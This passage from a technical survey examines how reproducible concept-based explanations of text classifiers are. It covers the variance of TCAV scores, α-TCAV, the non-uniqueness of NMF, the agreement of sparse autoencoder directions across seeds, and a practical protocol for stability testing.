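Averaging the scores of s independent runs divides the variance by s. Ten runs would reduce a standard deviation of 0.15 to about 0.05. To get a stable TCAV score, Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend dividing the random texts into several smaller samples and averaging the results. If the vector itself needs to be stable, they recommend using the difference of means with as many random texts as possible.

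### One large sample or several small ones

Schnoor and colleagues dispute the advice to divide the sample. Their α-TCAV uses all the texts for a single CAV and replaces the sign with a smooth function:

score of a text = Φ(κ·S/τ)

Here S is the text's sensitivity, and τ is the standard deviation that S would have over repeated samples. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which is 0.5 at zero and approaches 0 for large negative values and 1 for large positive values. The class score is the average over the class's texts.

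The constant κ sets how sharply the score changes. With κ = 1, a text's score estimates the probability that its true sensitivity is positive. With κ = 1/√(s − 1), the expected score equals that of s separate runs, and the variance is no larger.

The toy classifier shows when each approach works better. The results in the table are for 200 random texts and fixed concept texts. Each cell gives the average score, then its standard deviation over repetitions of the whole procedure.

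| Procedure | Sensitivity 0.4 | Sensitivity 0 |
|---|---|---|
| One CAV, sign | 0.99 / 0.08 | 0.50 / 0.50 |
| Ten CAVs from 20 texts each, signs averaged | 0.79 / 0.13 | 0.50 / 0.16 |
| One CAV, smooth, κ = 1 | 0.96 / 0.08 | 0.50 / 0.29 |
| One CAV, smooth, κ = 1/3 | 0.79 / 0.09 | 0.50 / 0.13 |

Dividing the sample makes the neutral concept's score much steadier. For the concept with a real effect, it makes the score less steady and pulls it towards 0.5, because each CAV comes from only 20 random texts.

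The two recommendations rest on different assumptions. Wenkmann and Garreau assume that the variance of a single run's score stays about the same when the sample shrinks, which is true for the neutral concept but not for the other. Schnoor and colleagues assume that a text's sensitivity is normally distributed over repeated samples and that its spread is known. They also let the concept examples vary, while Wenkmann and Garreau keep them fixed. Both groups would use one large sample to get a stable vector.

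Schnoor and colleagues tested α-TCAV on bird photographs, using ten attributes and ten species. The version matched to separate runs gave nearly the same average scores as those runs, with lower variance. It also ranked the concepts in almost the same order, so the choice between the two matters less to someone who only needs a ranking.

Larger samples did not correct a biased direction. An attribute can be common in some species and rare in others, so part of a CAV may represent the species. When the researchers compared the scores with a reference that weighted the species equally, the error of some smooth versions rose slightly as the sample grew, because the CAV was converging on a direction that differed from the reference.

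### Other concept examples and other layers

Repeated TCAV runs usually draw new random texts but keep the same concept texts, so they can't measure how much the result depends on the choice of concept texts. Suppose the toy example has 50 concept texts and N random texts, and each set has a total variance of 2. The difference of means then has a variance of 2/50 + 2/N, which stays above 0.04 however many random texts are used.

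Wenkmann and Garreau also varied the number of concept examples. Using more examples made the CAVs more stable at both BERT layers they tested, but they warn that a larger set can still represent the concept poorly.

Changing the source of the examples can matter more than changing their number, though most of the direct evidence comes from images. Wenkmann and Garreau cite Ramaswamy and colleagues (2023), who found that CAVs for the same concept can have a low cosine similarity when the examples come from different datasets. They also cite Nicolson and colleagues (2025), who found that a concept's direction varies between layers and with where the concept appears in the image.

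There is less evidence for text. In the study of anti-Asian abuse, the TCAV scores for implicit abuse differed between two sets of examples. The evidence on stability across layers is mixed. The toxic-comment classifier's scores agreed across layers, but in the BERT film-review classifier, the variance of the logistic-regression scores levelled off more than three times as high at layer 4 as at layer 2.

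The cosine similarity between CAVs from different layers can be misleading, because the same coordinate may have a different role in each layer. Comparing the concepts' signs and rankings is safer.

### NMF has no unique answer

For methods without concept labels, two runs can disagree even if both fit the embeddings perfectly. Take two texts with embeddings (2, 1) and (1, 2). NMF can rebuild them exactly in either of these ways:

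- With directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), the activations are 2 and 1 for one text, and 1 and 2 for the other. Both texts contain both concepts.
- With directions (2, 1) and (1, 2), each text has an activation of 1 for its own concept and 0 for the other. The texts have nothing in common.

The toy classifier gives the text at (1, 2) a score of −1. With concept directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), one concept adds 2 to the score and the other subtracts 2, leaving the constant of −1. With directions (2, 1) and (1, 2), the text contains only one concept, which has no effect on the score. Both explanations are arithmetically correct, and neither recovery accuracy nor reconstruction error can distinguish them.

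More varied texts can rule out the alternatives. If the table also contains (3, 0) and (0, 3), the directions (2, 1) and (1, 2) no longer work, because rebuilding (3, 0) from them would take a negative amount of (1, 2). NMF therefore has fewer possible solutions when some texts show one concept without the others. Fixing the random seed makes every run return the same answer but doesn't remove the alternatives.

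PCA has almost no such freedom, because its directions for a given table are unique apart from their signs, unless two of them explain exactly the same amount of variation. Yet *ConSim* ranked PCA below no explanation, so a repeatable explanation is not necessarily useful.

PCA gives a unique result only for a fixed table. Fel and colleagues extracted concepts from different subsets of the same images, using three image classifiers. NMF and k-means were the most stable methods, and PCA was highly unstable. When two PCA directions explain similar amounts of variation, a small change in the data can rotate or reorder them. A stability test should therefore vary the texts as well as the seed.

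### Sparse autoencoders across seeds

An SAE's random starting weights can affect which directions it learns. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. They used the Hungarian algorithm to match the two SAEs' directions one-to-one so that the average cosine was as high as possible. They counted a direction as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both had a cosine of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner.

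Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and checked how often each direction had a match in another run. They compared only the decoder vectors and allowed several directions to share a match. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, instead report the average absolute cosine similarity after one-to-one matching.

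| Study | Language model | SAE directions | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | 32,768 | 42% shared by two runs |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | 30% shared by two runs |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | 52% found in at least 95% of the other runs, 10% in at most 5% |
| Song and colleagues | General language model | – | Average cosine of 0.80 |

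The figures are not directly comparable, because the average cosine can be 0.80 even when many directions are below 0.7. The findings on TopK SAEs also conflict. Paulo and Belrose found them less stable than SAEs that penalise the total activation, while Song and colleagues found them more stable. In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) mention that the results may differ because the SAEs had different proportions of directions that never activate. Gerasimov and colleagues, like Paulo and Belrose, found TopK SAEs less stable, but the more stable type rebuilt the embeddings less accurately.

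A direction can look meaningful even if it appears in only one run, so a convincing description is not evidence that another run would find the same concept. One of Paulo and Belrose's SAEs had a direction for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations. Its description scored 0.87 out of 1 in an automatic test, but the closest direction in the other run had a cosine similarity of about 0.1 to it. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 model with random weights. The descriptions could still score well, but few directions reappeared across seeds.

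Removing four times as many unstable directions as stable ones still did less damage to GPT-2's predictions. Together, the unstable directions spanned much the same part of the embedding space in every run, so they were not pure noise. This resembles the NMF example, where (1, 0) and (0, 1) span the same plane as (2, 1) and (1, 2).

In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) report stability scores of 0.76 and 0.70 at two layers of an image classifier. However, they compared SAEs with different numbers of active directions, not different seeds. For different seeds, they quote a score of 0.5 from *Archetypal SAE* (2025), a study of image models.

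Comparable figures for text classifiers are hard to find, and the results for general language models may not apply to them. Paulo and Belrose found more agreement in smaller SAEs, and those that Le Bail and colleagues trained on BERT are much smaller than the ones in the table, but they were also trained on far fewer distinct texts. Measuring agreement for the classifier in question is the most reliable approach. Based on the AG News training times, eleven ClassifSAE runs would take about half an hour for BERT and two and a half hours for Llama 3.1 8B.

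### When the agreement is artificial

Runs agree automatically if they all start from the same point. *Archetypal SAE* introduces SAEs whose directions are weighted averages of fixed reference points, usually cluster centres, and reports that they are more stable. Brzozowski and Chung point out that the runs in that comparison started with identical directions. When they varied the starting directions on Pythia 160M, archetypal SAEs differed more between runs, with an average cosine distance of about 0.35, compared with 0.17 for ordinary SAEs.

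The cosine can also exaggerate agreement if all embeddings share a large common component, because directions that stay close to the average embedding will point roughly the same way. In Pythia 160M, the average cosine between cluster centres was 0.362, and it fell to 0.002 after Brzozowski and Chung subtracted the average embedding.

This problem is worse for NMF, whose directions contain no negative numbers. Two long vectors with coordinates drawn at random between 0 and 1 have a cosine of about 0.75, which is above the usual threshold of 0.7. The two NMF solutions for the texts at (2, 1) and (1, 2) also pass the threshold, with a cosine of 0.89 for each matched pair, although they give different explanations. A better check for NMF is to run the same held-out texts through both solutions and correlate the activations of each matched pair.

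### A practical protocol

Researchers have no agreed rule for when to discard an unstable concept. The thresholds in this protocol are reasonable starting points.

For labelled concepts:

1. Compute the CAV as a difference of means, using every available random text.
2. Draw 100 new samples from the concept texts and the random texts, with replacement, and recompute the CAV for each. This takes little time because the embeddings are already available.
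3. Report the average cosine with the original CAV and how often the average sensitivity for the class keeps its sign.
4. When reporting a standard TCAV score, include its standard deviation and the number of runs. A single score has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so averaging 100 independent runs brings the standard error down to 0.05 or less.
5. Repeat the analysis at a neighbouring layer and, if possible, with concept examples from another source.

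If the sign changes in more than 5% of the samples, the direction of the effect is unresolved. The classifier may ignore the concept, or the examples may be too few or too mixed to show its effect. If the sign depends on the source of the examples, the concept needs a narrower definition before anyone reports a score.

For directions found without labels:

1. Run the method eleven times, with a different seed, different starting directions and a different random 90% of the texts each time. Use one run as the reference.
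2. Match its directions to those of the other ten runs and count how often each one reappears. For SAEs, use a cosine of at least 0.7 after subtracting the average embedding before training. For NMF, use the correlation between activations, and compare it with the correlation for randomly paired directions.
3. Repeat with half and twice as many concepts. A direction that splits into narrower ones may still be useful, but its name should cover all of them.
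4. Beside each concept's name, report its number of reappearances and the range of its importance. Also report the rank correlation between runs.

Reappearing in at least nine of ten runs is a workable minimum, because a direction with an even chance of reappearing in each run would do so only about 1% of the time. Meeting this minimum does not show that the direction would reappear in 95% of all runs. Even ten matches in ten runs are compatible with a true rate of 74%, and ruling out a rate below 95% would take 59 matches in 59 runs.

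A direction that falls short of nine should be left out of the explanation if removing it hardly changes any predictions. If removing it changes many predictions, the next step is to look for a group of directions that covers the same part of the embedding space in every run, and to report the effect of removing the whole group.
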